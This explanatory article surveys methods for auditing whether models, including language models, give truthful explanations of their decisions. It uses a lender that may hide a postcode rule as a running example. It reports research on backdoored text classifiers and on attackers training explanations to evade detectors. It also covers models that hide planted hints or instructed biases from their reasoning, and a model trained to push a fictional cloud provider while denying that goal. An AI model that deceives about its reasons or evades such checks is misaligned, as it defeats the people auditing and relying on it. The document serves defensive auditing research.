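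For Anchors-style rules, Bressan and colleagues proved lower and upper bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. Both bounds use refinements of that number, one of which leaves out regions where everyone gets the same decision. Suppose the lender's regions divide the population into 100 equal groups. Learning the approval rate in each group to within about one percentage point then takes on the order of 100/0.01² queries, again a million. This agreement suggests that the million in the worked example mostly reflects the precision demanded rather than the details of one proof.

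Part of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's lower bound holds even if the auditor already knows the model completely, because a rule's error rate depends on who applies, and the model contains no record of that. They conclude that the only way forward is to give the auditor more access to the model. Such an auditor would still need data about applicants but would not need to query the lender further.

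### Drawing applicants from inside the region

These theorems assume that the auditor sees randomly drawn applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose this as the realistic case for providers that disclose as little as possible. But a local rule specifies the region where it applies, so an auditor who can submit applications can limit them to people who earn less than $45,000 and request more than $200,000.

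Suppose the rule is wrong for 10% of the people in its region. Each applicant drawn from that region then has a 90% chance of agreeing with it. The chance that 29 applicants all agree is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, so 29 queries give a 95% chance of at least one contradiction. This elementary calculation is not from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg and does not affect their theorem. It does not depend on the region's size, because every query is drawn from inside the region. An auditor relying on random applicants would need about 2,900 of them to get 29 in a region that holds 1% of the population, and about 570,000 in the ten-dimensional sphere example.

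| Share of the region where the rule is wrong | Queries for a 95% chance of a contradiction |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Choosing the applicants explains only part of the drop from a million queries to 29. The 29 queries also answer an easier question, which is whether one particular rule has exceptions. To estimate the explainability loss at the original precision, the auditor would still have to test about 100 explanations with about 10,000 applicants each, or a million queries in total. At a locality of 1%, choosing the applicants doesn't reduce that total, because the auditor can no longer reuse one pool for every region. It does reduce the total when regions are much smaller.

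How much a contradiction proves depends on what the lender claimed in its letter. If the lender wrote that it refuses everyone in the region, a single approval refutes the letter. Rules produced by Anchors usually come with a weaker claim, for instance that the rule holds for 95% of the region, so the auditor should expect some contradictions and has to estimate their rate. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), a theoretical study of how explanations help auditors, shows that the number of queries needed grows with 1/*Δ*², where *Δ* is the error allowed in the estimate. By its formula, an estimate good to within ten percentage points takes 185 queries at 95% confidence.

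The applicants also have to resemble the real people in the region. If the auditor spreads invented incomes evenly between zero and $45,000, the 10% applies only to those invented applicants. A lender may also recognise 29 applications that all match one letter more easily than 29 random ones.

A language model's explanation sometimes includes a rule too, such as rejecting every candidate without a degree. The auditor can then write 29 varied candidates without degrees and use the same table, repeating any surprising cases to rule out chance.

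### What a truthful explanation would save

A counterfactual, another kind of explanation, could settle the postcode question at once if it is true. It gives the nearest input that would have received the other decision, such as the same application with an income of $46,000. Yadav and colleagues study linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. A classifier is sensitive to a feature if changing that feature alone can change the decision. They prove that an auditor can determine this with no chance of error from one truthful counterfactual.

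The boundary between approval and refusal is flat, so the shortest path to it meets it at a right angle and changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If a point of postcode rating has twice the weight of a point of income in the lender's model, the nearest approved application differs twice as much in postcode rating as in income. If the postcode rating doesn't change, its weight is zero.

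Without explanations, the auditor would have to test random pairs that differ only in the postcode, about 299 of them if 1% of pairs get different decisions. Yadav and colleagues found that explanations also greatly reduce the number of queries needed for decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no tests. The explanation is then the list of tests the applicant went through. On records of credit card defaults, their auditor needed 17 to 54 queries on average, depending on the tree's size, to discover that a tree used the applicant's sex, compared with 176 to 905 for random testing.

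All of these savings assume that the provider returns true decisions and true explanations. An auditor who suspects the explanations therefore can't use the one-query method, because the explanation is its only evidence. The lender in the example could reply with the income at which it would approve the applicant at her current postcode. That application would succeed, so submitting it would not expose the deception. But if all features are on comparable scales, it is about 2.2 times as far from her original application as the true counterfactual, which is the nearest one. The auditor would conclude from the unchanged postcode that postcode has no weight.

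Yadav and colleagues suggest testing such a reply by trying random inputs that are closer to the applicant than the reported one. If any of them gets the other decision, the reported input was not the nearest. In the lender's case, if the model has only the two features, about 22% of the closer inputs would be approved, so a dozen queries would probably find one. If the model has 24 features and the other 22 carry no weight, the share drops to about 1% and the auditor would need about 300 queries, which is no better than sending the random pairs.

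They reach a similar conclusion about Anchors. Verifying a rule's stated accuracy takes on the order of 1/*Δ*² queries, while looking for pairs that respond to the feature takes on the order of 1/*Δ*, so they recommend ignoring the explanations of a provider that is likely to lie. This is good advice for someone who wants to know whether the model uses postcodes, but less useful to someone who has to prove that the letter is false. The exception is a letter that denies using postcodes, because showing that the model uses them also proves the letter false.

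The check also depends on the provider answering queries with its real model. Yadav and colleagues say that no auditor can detect from the answers that a provider used another model for every query, and they propose giving the real model to a trusted third party.

### Whether clever queries beat random ones

An auditor might save queries by choosing each one based on the answers so far. *Active Fairness Auditing* works out how much this can save when an estimate of the gap in approval rates has to be manipulation-proof, meaning that it still holds after a later switch of models. Its method also works for other properties that depend only on the inputs and the model, such as the share of applicants whose decision depends on their postcode, which a letter may falsely give as zero.

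If the company never switches, random sampling estimates the gap to within *ε* with about 1/*ε*² queries. A guarantee that still holds after a switch can require far more queries. In one of the paper's examples, the company refuses everyone in one group and can accept or refuse each of the *n* people in the other. Random sampling needs only 24 answers to estimate the gap to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence, whatever *n* is. For a manipulation-proof estimate, the auditor has to query about half of the *n* people, because the company can later reverse its decision on everyone the auditor left out.

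The paper describes the best possible strategy as a game. The auditor names an applicant, an opponent picks whichever decision is least helpful, and the auditor rules out every model that disagrees with that decision. The game ends when the remaining models' gaps all lie within 2*ε* of one another. For a class of models *H*, Cost(*H*) is the number of rounds under perfect play, which is also the fewest queries that any non-random strategy can guarantee.

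| Strategy | Queries for a manipulation-proof estimate, ignoring constants | Can an auditor carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | (1/*ε*²) · log(number of models in *H*) | Yes |
| Perfect play | Cost(*H*) | No, except for very small classes |
| Approximation to perfect play | Cost(*H*) · log(number of models) · log(number of possible inputs) | Yes, but it requires training many models |

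If the lender's class contains a million models and *ε* is 0.1, the expression for random sampling gives about 1,400 queries. An optimal strategy might need far fewer, but the auditor can't easily find out how many. The paper proves that even approximating Cost(*H*) is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

It also has an encouraging result for plain estimation, which does not protect against a switch. For linear classifiers whose two groups of applicants each follow a bell-shaped distribution, the auditor needs about as many queries as there are features, or 1/*ε*², whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. With 24 features and a tolerance of one percentage point, those figures are roughly 24 and 10,000, although the logarithmic factor on the 24 is substantial. The auditor gets the lower figure by changing one feature at a time and searching for the value at which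 the decision flips.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, answer a question about query counts that *Active Fairness Auditing* had left open. Their auditor learns how the model treats members of different groups relative to each other, without reconstructing the model. The number of queries depends on how many of these comparisons a model in the class could change one at a time, since the auditor has to check each of those separately. If a company falsifies some answers, the auditor can use more queries to repeat each comparison and take the majority answer, as long as each comparison has less than a 50% chance of being false. This fails if a lender lies every time a comparison would reveal the effect of postcode, because repeating the question produces the same lie.

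The savings shrink as the lender's model becomes more flexible. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, written two years before the canary study, take the extreme case of a company whose models can produce any pattern of decisions whatsoever. An answer about one applicant then reveals nothing about any other. They prove that after the audit the gap can still vary over a range of

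2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried),

where 2 is the full range, from one group getting every approval to the other getting every approval. It makes no difference which members of each group the auditor picked. After querying a tenth of each group, the auditor has narrowed the range from 2 to 1.8. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of model the company uses is in the same position, because then nothing rules out any pattern.

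Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can memorise any training set up to some size and still predict well on other inputs. They conclude that no strategy beats random sampling on the large models now in use. This step is less secure, because it shows only that no strategy can reduce the remaining range below a certain floor. Some strategies could still get closer to that floor than others.

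Their experiments support the general pattern. They trained linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees (large collections of small trees) on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes, using 500 combinations of settings. They measured each combination's capacity by how well it could fit random labels, then measured how far the gap could still move after a random audit of 10% of the data. Models with more capacity left more room for manipulation. The most flexible trees left almost the entire range open on the student and income data, while linear models left very little open on the two larger datasets.

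The models that predicted best were mostly easy to audit, so a company that cares only about accuracy will probably choose one of those. But a dishonest company can deliberately choose a more flexible model. In most of the tests, switching to the hardest setting to audit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

A regulator could therefore help the lender's auditor considerably by requiring a simple scorecard with published features and no manual exceptions. A few queries would then tell the auditor a lot, as long as the lender answers them honestly. No comparable restriction exists for a language model that decides on loans. Such a model can fit almost any pattern of approvals, so its answers about some applicants do little to constrain how it treats the rest. For this kind of certificate, the auditor should probably plan the number of queries as if selecting them cleverly gave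 no advantage.

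## Comparing an explanation with the model's behaviour on edited inputs

An auditor who can't certify how a language model treats every applicant can still test its explanations one at a time. The simplest test takes one query and compares the stated reason with the text of the application. Tests that take more queries edit the application and compare the model's new decision with what the explanation implied. Any of these tests can show that a reason is false or incomplete, but showing that anyone meant it to mislead takes separate evidence.

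### Checking that the reason comes from the input

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* proposes a one-query check, Groundedness Drift, for text classifiers that an attacker may have tampered with. The auditor asks the classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary, then measures how much of the summary comes from the input:

drift = 1 − max(word overlap, clause similarity).

Word overlap is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input. Clause similarity is the summary's highest similarity to any one clause of the input, with rarer words given more weight. In one film review from the study's data, the writer complains that they "had to look away" and calls the film "god awful". An honest summary might be "The reviewer had to look away from an awful film". Three of the summary's five content words are in the review, so its drift is at most 0.4. If a hidden trigger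 forces the label "positive", the summary might instead be "A delightful and moving story", which shares no content words with the review and has a drift of 1.

Honest summaries drift too, because models paraphrase, so the auditor has to measure how much drift is normal. The method runs the classifier on 256 inputs known to be clean and groups their scores by the label the model predicted. The threshold for each label is the score that only 5% of its clean inputs exceed. A new input is suspicious if it scores above the threshold for its predicted label. Separate thresholds make sense because honest summaries may follow the text more closely for some labels than for others.

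The check therefore takes one query per explanation, after 256 queries to set the thresholds. Even with that many queries, the thresholds are imprecise. If the four labels are equally common, each threshold is based on about 64 examples, only about three of which lie above it, so the real false-positive rate could easily be 2% or 8% instead of the intended 5%.

The tests used two open models with seven billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and five datasets: two of film reviews and one each of questions, online comments and news articles. The attacker's trigger was a rare string such as "cf", a pair of such strings, a fixed sentence, or a more natural sentence about shopping with friends. The AUROC was above 0.98 in 37 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. The three exceptions were all Qwen on news articles. The lowest score, 0.749, was for the shopping sentence, and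 about half of those attacks passed. Mistral scored 0.996 with the same trigger and dataset, so the failure seems to depend on how the particular model writes its summaries.

Groundedness Drift did better than every alternative in the paper. One alternative, which checked whether the model's written reasoning agreed with its answer, missed at least 88% of the attacks in 36 of the 40 combinations. This is probably because a tampered model can easily write reasoning that agrees with a forced answer, whereas the input contains little that supports that answer.

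The check flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs. However, to compare the detectors fairly, the paper chose every threshold afterwards from the clean test examples themselves. This guarantees a rate of 5% or less, so the result is little evidence of how the check would perform in use. A smaller test on Qwen instead set its thresholds from the 256 examples. It averaged the scores of five summaries per input and flagged 3% to 7% of clean inputs.

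Groundedness Drift would be almost useless against the lender. Every application lists income, so a letter that falsely gives income as the reason scores as well as an honest one. It catches reasons that have no basis in the input. Such reasons are typical when an attacker has trained a model to give false labels and ignored its explanations.

### Testing the quoted evidence

The AUROC of the Groundedness Drift check on news articles fell to between 0.37 and 0.57 once the attacker trained the explanations to pass it. It was below 0.5 for three of the four triggers, which means explanations for attacked articles usually looked better grounded than honest ones.

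For this case the paper adds a second check, Unsupported Groundedness, which runs only on inputs that pass the first. It asks whether the evidence that the model quotes really supports the label:

1. Ask for the label again, with two exact quotes from the article as evidence, and discard any quote that is not in the article.
2. Classify each quote alone.
3. Classify the quotes together, without the rest of the article.
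4. Classify the article with the quotes deleted.
5. Classify up to five parts of the article separately, such as the title and the first sentence.

The method computes two scores from the answers. The first measures how far the single quotes favour some other label over the stated one. The second is the share of the remaining tests that count against the explanation. A test counts against it if a part of the article or the combined quotes got a different label, or if deleting the quotes changed nothing. The method ranks both scores against those of clean articles and flags the article if the higher rank is extreme.

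The comparison with clean articles is essential because a deletion test alone can easily mislead. If an article mentions football in every sentence, deleting two sentences will not change its topic. Similarly, if an applicant has a low income, heavy debts and a record of missed payments, the model might still refuse them after the income is deleted, even if income was a real reason for the refusal.

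These steps take 11 queries, including the first check, and the paper's implementation allows up to 12. Clean articles took 8.8 to 9.8 queries on average. Preparing the thresholds with 256 clean articles would therefore take more than 2,000 queries, too many for most outside auditors unless they can use the same preparation for many cases.

The extra queries helped only a little. Against the trained explanations, the AUROC rose to between 0.63 and 0.67. With the cut-off set to flag 10% of clean articles, 46% to 63% of the attacks passed, and with it set to flag 20%, 43% to 51% passed. Those cut-offs were chosen using the test data. With cut-offs that an auditor could have set in advance, 58% to 72% of the attacks passed. Badly formatted answers explain only part of this, since at least half of the attacks with valid quotes passed too. The researchers tested the trained explanations on only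 one model and one dataset, so the figures for other systems could be better or worse.

### Why a tampered model is a poor judge of its own evidence

The second check relies on the suspect model for every label. If the model quotes the sentence that contains the trigger, that sentence gets the forced label when classified alone, and the article gets its proper label back when the auditor deletes the sentence. The quote therefore looks both sufficient and necessary, as good evidence should. This result is correct in the sense that the sentence did cause the decision, but the sentence has nothing to do with the article's topic, and the tampered model can't be relied on to reveal that.

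Classifying the parts of the article separately may still help, since most parts don't contain the trigger. A person or an untampered model could also read the quote and see that it doesn't support the label. The paper notes that using a second model would add to the cost. This is a modest burden for an outside auditor, because queries to the second model don't count toward the limit on queries to the audited system.

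A lender that controls the system's output has an even easier task than the attacker. Requests to classify a quotation, or an application with the income deleted, look nothing like ordinary customers' requests. The lender can recognise them and return whatever answers make the original explanation look sound.

### Planting a hint

An auditor can also give a language model a reason to choose an answer and check whether the model discloses it. The auditor asks a question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, an honest explanation should mention the hint. The method dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that biased cues in a prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning.

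In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which have publicly available weights and write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with several kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints presented this answer as a Stanford professor's opinion, as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, as part of the question's metadata, as what an automatic grader expected, or as taken from an answer key without authorisation. When a hint led a model to the wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

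These five written hints worked 10,276 times, about a third of the attempts, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

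The measured rate depends heavily on the judge as well as the model. Young also used a second method, which accepted certain key phrases as acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. For the professor hint, this method gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. Much of this gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor without saying that the opinion affected the answer. There were no human labels to show which figure is more accurate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, far above the 39% that Young says an earlier Anthropic study found for the same model. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. An auditor can therefore compare two models under the same hints and the same judge, but should not read much into a single rate.

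Anyone who sees only the final answer may learn much less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the same models' reasoning and final answers separately for words related to the hint. Of 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, 55.4% had such words only in the reasoning, and 11.8% had them in neither the reasoning nor the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had them in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

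This is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. The search counted any use of common words such as "source" or "evaluation", which are more likely to appear in long reasoning than in a short answer. The prompt also asked only for one of four options, so an answer that leaves out the hint may contain no explanation. An auditor testing the lender's model should explicitly ask for a reason, as an applicant would.

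Each test takes two queries, one with a hint and one without, but the auditor learns nothing about the explanation if the hint doesn't change the answer. If hints change answers as often as they did in *Lie to Me*, the auditor needs about six queries for each explanation they can judge, or between three and four if they compare each unhinted answer with the answers to five different hints. With the lender's model, the hint could be a note on the application saying that the branch manager expects a refusal.

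The result would apply only to the note, however. An explanation that acknowledges the influence of a manager's opinion may still leave out the influence of the postcode. There is some evidence that performance on hints carries over poorly to other cases. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for training models to give more faithful reasoning that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only two on ordinary benchmark questions.

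### Looking for reasons that the model leaves out

Arcuschin and colleagues edit details that real applications contain, such as an applicant's religion, instead of adding artificial hints. They count the pairs of inputs in which the edit changed the decision in each direction, and test whether one direction is more common than chance would explain. They then check the reasoning in those pairs, and treat the factor as disclosed if more than 30% of them cite the edited detail. In the loan decisions that changed with religion, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

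They also tested the method on biases they had created themselves, which is close to the lender's case. They gave Gemma 3 27B standing instructions to favour or disfavour applicants with certain features, and told it either to keep this out of its reasoning or to state it. The method found 85% of the secret biases and flagged none of the open ones. It missed the rest because the model's legitimate financial reasoning used related terms, which the software counted as disclosure. The same could happen with the lender's letters if, for example, they mentioned property values, which are related to postcode but are also a normal consideration.

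Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as disclosed even when the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, called demographic details in loan applications "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the decisions show that such details did matter, the model has made a false statement, which is a more serious finding than an omission. An auditor looking for deception should therefore change this definition of disclosure and record denials separately.

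This method measures a system's general tendencies and takes too many queries to use on a single letter. The researchers tested each factor on 766 to 2,500 applications, with two edited versions of each application. Stopping early when the result was clear saved about a third of the queries. They needed so many applications because the effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points.

### Asking the model what would change its decision

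An auditor can get a more specific claim by asking the model to edit the input. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) did this with three queries in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. The model classifies a text, makes the smallest edit that it expects to change its answer, and then classifies the edited text. If the answer doesn't change, the model was wrong about what its decision depended on.

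The results depended heavily on model size. With a plain prompt, a Llama model with one billion parameters edited film reviews in a way that changed its own verdict 3.0% of the time, while a Qwen model with 72 billion did so 94.0% of the time. The small model had no evident reason to hide anything and was probably bad at the task. A failure is therefore stronger evidence of deception when it comes from a capable model, especially if the model's other edits usually work.

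An auditor who judges explanations by how sensible they look can end up preferring less accurate ones. Kalyvas and colleagues tried a prompt that made the model list the decisive words before it edited them. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, this raised the share of edits that fell on words human annotators had marked as evidence from 42.5% to 60.2%. But the explanations became less accurate, as the edits changed the model's verdict in 82.4% of cases instead of 92.0%.

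Passing this test doesn't show that an explanation is complete, because the lender can truthfully name an income that would have led to approval and still leave out the postcode. The auditor can expose the omission only by making an edit that the model did not suggest.

### Whether an explanation helps a reader predict decisions

An explanation should also help people predict what happens in similar cases. If a lender's letter says it refused an applicant because of low income, a reader should be better at guessing how the lender will treat the next applicant. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. To test it, they ask a person or another model to predict the original model's answers to altered questions, first without the explanation and then with it, and measure how much the predictions improve.

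Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave this task to 28 people, using explanations that GPT-4 had written for yes-or-no questions. With the explanations, people's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When models made the predictions instead, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. The effect also depended on how the researchers had altered the questions, and for people it ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of six.

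Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a larger test with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They took 7,000 pairs of cases from datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in most pairs differed in one or two features. Five models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the answer to the second case from the answer to the first, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

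gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, for example, the gain is eight of a possible 30 percentage points, or 27%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how the models decide.

In 5% to 15% of cases, however, all five predictors read the explanation and still predicted the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved, contradicting the principle it had given for its first answer. Each model answered each question only once, though, so some of these failures may be due to chance.

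In income predictions, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the paired inputs differed in education, while differences in race or sex had almost no effect. The failures therefore did not look like an effort to hide prejudice. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant features.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean the explanations are bad, since the predictor may have ignored them. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task and the names of the possible labels scored above 70%. This is surprisingly high, because the classifier was wrong in half of the test cases and a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. In a task about occupations,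 the predictors did equally well with an explanation that linked dentists to dental terms and with one that offered only academic terms as evidence against "dentist". The predictors seem to have relied mainly on what they already knew about the task.

Hiding the labels behind names such as "Class 1" created a different problem, because the best-scoring explanation then only identified the label behind each name and added nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation of this kind as a baseline, and using more cases that the classifier gets wrong.

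The lender's auditor faces the same difficulty. Any predictor will guess many decisions correctly, even without the letter, by assuming that lenders refuse people with low incomes. The auditor should choose applications for which ordinary lending criteria and the suspected postcode rule lead to different decisions.

Each pair requires only two queries, because the predictors don't query the audited system. But measuring an average gain takes many pairs. Suppose explanations correct a wrong prediction in 14% of pairs and make a right one wrong in 6%, for a gain of eight percentage points. By a standard calculation, the auditor needs about 240 pairs, or 480 queries, for an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the 5% significance level.

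### Repeating the edits

Karvonen and colleagues collect 30 responses to every version of a prompt to account for randomness. In one case, 26 of Gemma 3 27B's 30 responses misdescribed the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. When they renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses did, so the original names had evidently caused the error. A typical investigation tries 5 to 15 such edits, so it takes 150 to 450 queries plus 30 for the original prompt.

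These experiments would still have been needed even with access to the target model's internal activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model three tools for interpreting those activations and asked it to predict which edits would change the target's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools often detected both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that the detail caused the behaviour.

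Studies give conflicting evidence about whether models know their own reasons. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. They take this as a sign of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on the same data about how edits change the behaviour of one of them. The other model learned to predict these changes just as well, and the result was the same when the researchers swapped the models' roles. The two studies' tasks and models differ too much for either result to refute the other. The question matters to an auditor because a model can't deliberately hide a cause it doesn't know about.

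| Check | Queries to the audited system | Preparation or further needs |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness Drift | 1 per explanation | 256 clean inputs |
| Planted hint | 2 per attempt, about 6 per explanation worth judging | A judge to read the explanation |
| Model's own edit | 3 per explanation | More if answers vary at random |
| Unsupported Groundedness | Up to 12 per explanation | More than 2,000 queries on clean inputs |
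| Repeated edits, as in Karvonen and colleagues | 180 to 480 per behaviour | A person or model to choose the edits |
| Predicting altered cases | 2 per pair, hundreds to rate a system | People or models to make predictions |
| Search for unstated factors, as in Arcuschin and colleagues | About 1,500 to 5,000 per factor | A judge to read the explanations |

### A worked example with the lender

Suppose the lender now uses a language model to decide on loans. The model has refused an applicant with an income of $40,000, and the letter gives the income as the reason. An auditor with fewer than 20 queries could combine the model's own edit with a change of postcode. The results below are invented.

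1. The auditor submits the original application five times, each in a new session. The model refuses every time and cites income.
2. In one of those sessions, the auditor asks for the smallest change that would have led to approval. The model replies that an income of $52,000 would have been enough.
3. The auditor submits the application five times with an income of $52,000 and nothing else changed. The model approves it every time.
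4. The auditor goes back to the income of $40,000 and submits the application five times with a different postcode, along with any details that depend on it, such as commute distance. The model approves it every time.
5. In another of the original sessions, the auditor asks whether a different postcode alone would have changed the decision. The model says no.

In the simple pair of income and postcode queries, a refusal at a higher income may only mean that the increase was too small. The second step removes this ambiguity because the increase came from the model's output, so a refusal at $52,000 would have contradicted the model's explanation.

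The repeats make chance an unlikely explanation. If the postcode made no difference, the probability that all five approvals among the ten applications would fall on the edited version is 1 in 252. Approval of only two of the five edited applications would have been much weaker evidence, because chance alone would put both approvals on the edited version about 22% of the time.

After 16 queries, the auditor knows that income mattered and that the letter left out the postcode. In response to the last query, the model explicitly denies using the postcode, and its decisions contradict that denial. The denial could still come from a model that doesn't know how it uses postcodes, or from a lender that told it what to say. The auditor should ask this question last, because anyone at the lender who reads it will know what the audit is looking for.

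## Telling a deliberate falsehood from a mistake

The auditor needs further queries to find out whether the lender's model is deliberately giving a false answer when it denies using the postcode, or can't accurately report how it reaches its decisions.

### What would be evidence of intent

The best evidence of deliberate falsehood an outsider can get is that the model gives the true reason when nothing depends on the answer, a false one when the truth would have bad consequences, and the true one again when those consequences are removed. Neither ignorance nor random error explains this pattern. A model that couldn't identify the true reason would get it wrong in the neutral setting too, and random errors would turn up about equally often in every setting. Removing the consequences at the end guards against the possibility that the extra text merely confused the model.

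Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, give a precise version of the neutral setting. They study knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. To find out what a model believes, they start from a prompt that pressures it to answer falsely, then remove the pressure and change as little else as possible. If the model now gives a different answer with high probability, they count that answer as its belief, provided the new prompt contains no competing incentive.

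In one experiment, researchers asked models multiple-choice questions and kept a question only if the model chose the same letter in all 10 neutral runs, whether or not that letter was correct. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards another answer.

Ten identical answers rule out random guessing among four letters, which would produce them only about once in 262,000 attempts. But a model that gives its usual answer only 74% of the time will still give it ten times in a row about 5% of the time. One different answer under pressure is therefore weak evidence of a lie, and the auditor should repeat the pressured question as well.

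For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked eight families of models questions neutrally and then under pressure, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about 25% of them changed. In many of the doubtful cases, the model had switched its answer to agree with the user. A hint sometimes changes an answer at random, and such changes had originally been labelled as deception.

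If a model stands by a false answer when asked "Are you sure?", it has probably not made a random slip, but it may still be sincerely wrong rather than lying.

### A sequence of queries for the lender

The auditor can apply this to the refused application. The earlier queries showed that changing its postcode leads to approval. The results below are invented.

1. The auditor looks for a harmless feature that affects the decision as clearly as the postcode does. With a longer repayment period and nothing else changed, the model approves the application five times out of five.
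2. In ten new sessions, the auditor submits the original application and asks which items on a list would have changed the decision if they had been different. The list includes the postcode, the repayment period and several others. The auditor says that the answer is for a routine check of the records. The model names both the postcode and the repayment period every time.
3. In five more sessions, the auditor says instead that the answer is for the applicant's solicitor, who is considering a discrimination claim. The model names the repayment period every time and the postcode never.
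4. In a last five sessions, the solicitor is considering a complaint about a letter that arrived late. The model names both features again.

This takes 25 queries. If the setting made no difference, the chance of all five omissions falling in the discrimination sessions rather than the routine ones would be about 1 in 3,000. For the comparison with the late letter, the chance is 1 in 252.

The repayment period is there to test the model's self-knowledge. A model that correctly reports the effect of one feature can evidently report effects of that size, so a general inability to explain itself is a poor excuse for leaving out the postcode. Other results would point elsewhere:

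| Routine check | Discrimination claim | Late letter | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the postcode | Omits it | Names it | The omission follows the gain |
| Names the postcode | Omits it | Omits it | Any mention of a solicitor makes the model guarded |
| Omits both features | Omits both | Omits both | The model doesn't know what drives its decisions |
| Omits only the postcode | Omits only the postcode | Omits only the postcode | A blanket rule against mentioning postcodes, or a blind spot about them |
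| Varies | Varies | Varies | Chance |

A deceptive lender's main way to escape this test is a blanket rule. If the lender instructs its model never to mention postcodes, the model will leave them out even when the lender gains nothing by it. The rule is deliberate, but evidence of this is more likely to come from the lender's staff and documents than from queries.

Even if the model omits the postcode only when there is something to gain, that doesn't prove it planned the omission. It may have learned a reflex from its training text, where people deny things when lawyers mention discrimination. The auditor can test for this by changing the threat, for example to a regulator's fine or a newspaper story, and leaving out the words "solicitor" and "discrimination". A reflex tied to those words should weaken, while a model that protects the lender's interests should still omit the postcode. A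 sufficiently broad reflex would also persist, but it is hard to say how such a reflex differs from a plan. If the lender itself arranged the omission, it matters little whether the model planned it, because people chose the goal.

### When the neutral setting misleads

The sequence assumes that the model believes the same thing in every session. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model for which this seems untrue. When its instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer, the model answered questions about computer chips by steering the user towards renting from Bird Labs, an invented cloud provider, and denied having this goal. For users on the free tier, it behaved like the original model.

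The researchers examined both denials with a classifier trained on a model's internal activations. It told the enterprise denials apart from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. For the free-tier denials, the AUROC was 0.75, and at a 2% false-positive rate the classifier caught only 2% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with free users, the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal.

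The neutral and pressured settings should differ as little as possible. If an auditor ran the neutral setting on a free account and the pressured one on an enterprise account, the model would deny the goal in both, and the auditor might conclude that the model had no information about it.

Role-play can cause the opposite error. Hopkins and colleagues describe a model that plays a drug company's spokesperson and blames a recall on packaging when the real concern was contamination. The model may be lying, or it may have adopted different beliefs along with the role. An auditor who wants a clean comparison shouldn't give the model a role.

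An indirect question can reveal a belief that the model denies when asked. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then asked for translations in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. One of these models translated "I went to the bakery" into French using "je suis allée", the feminine form. On new tasks of this sort, the models acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for another. A lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the belief is missing, because a model can often complete the task without using it.

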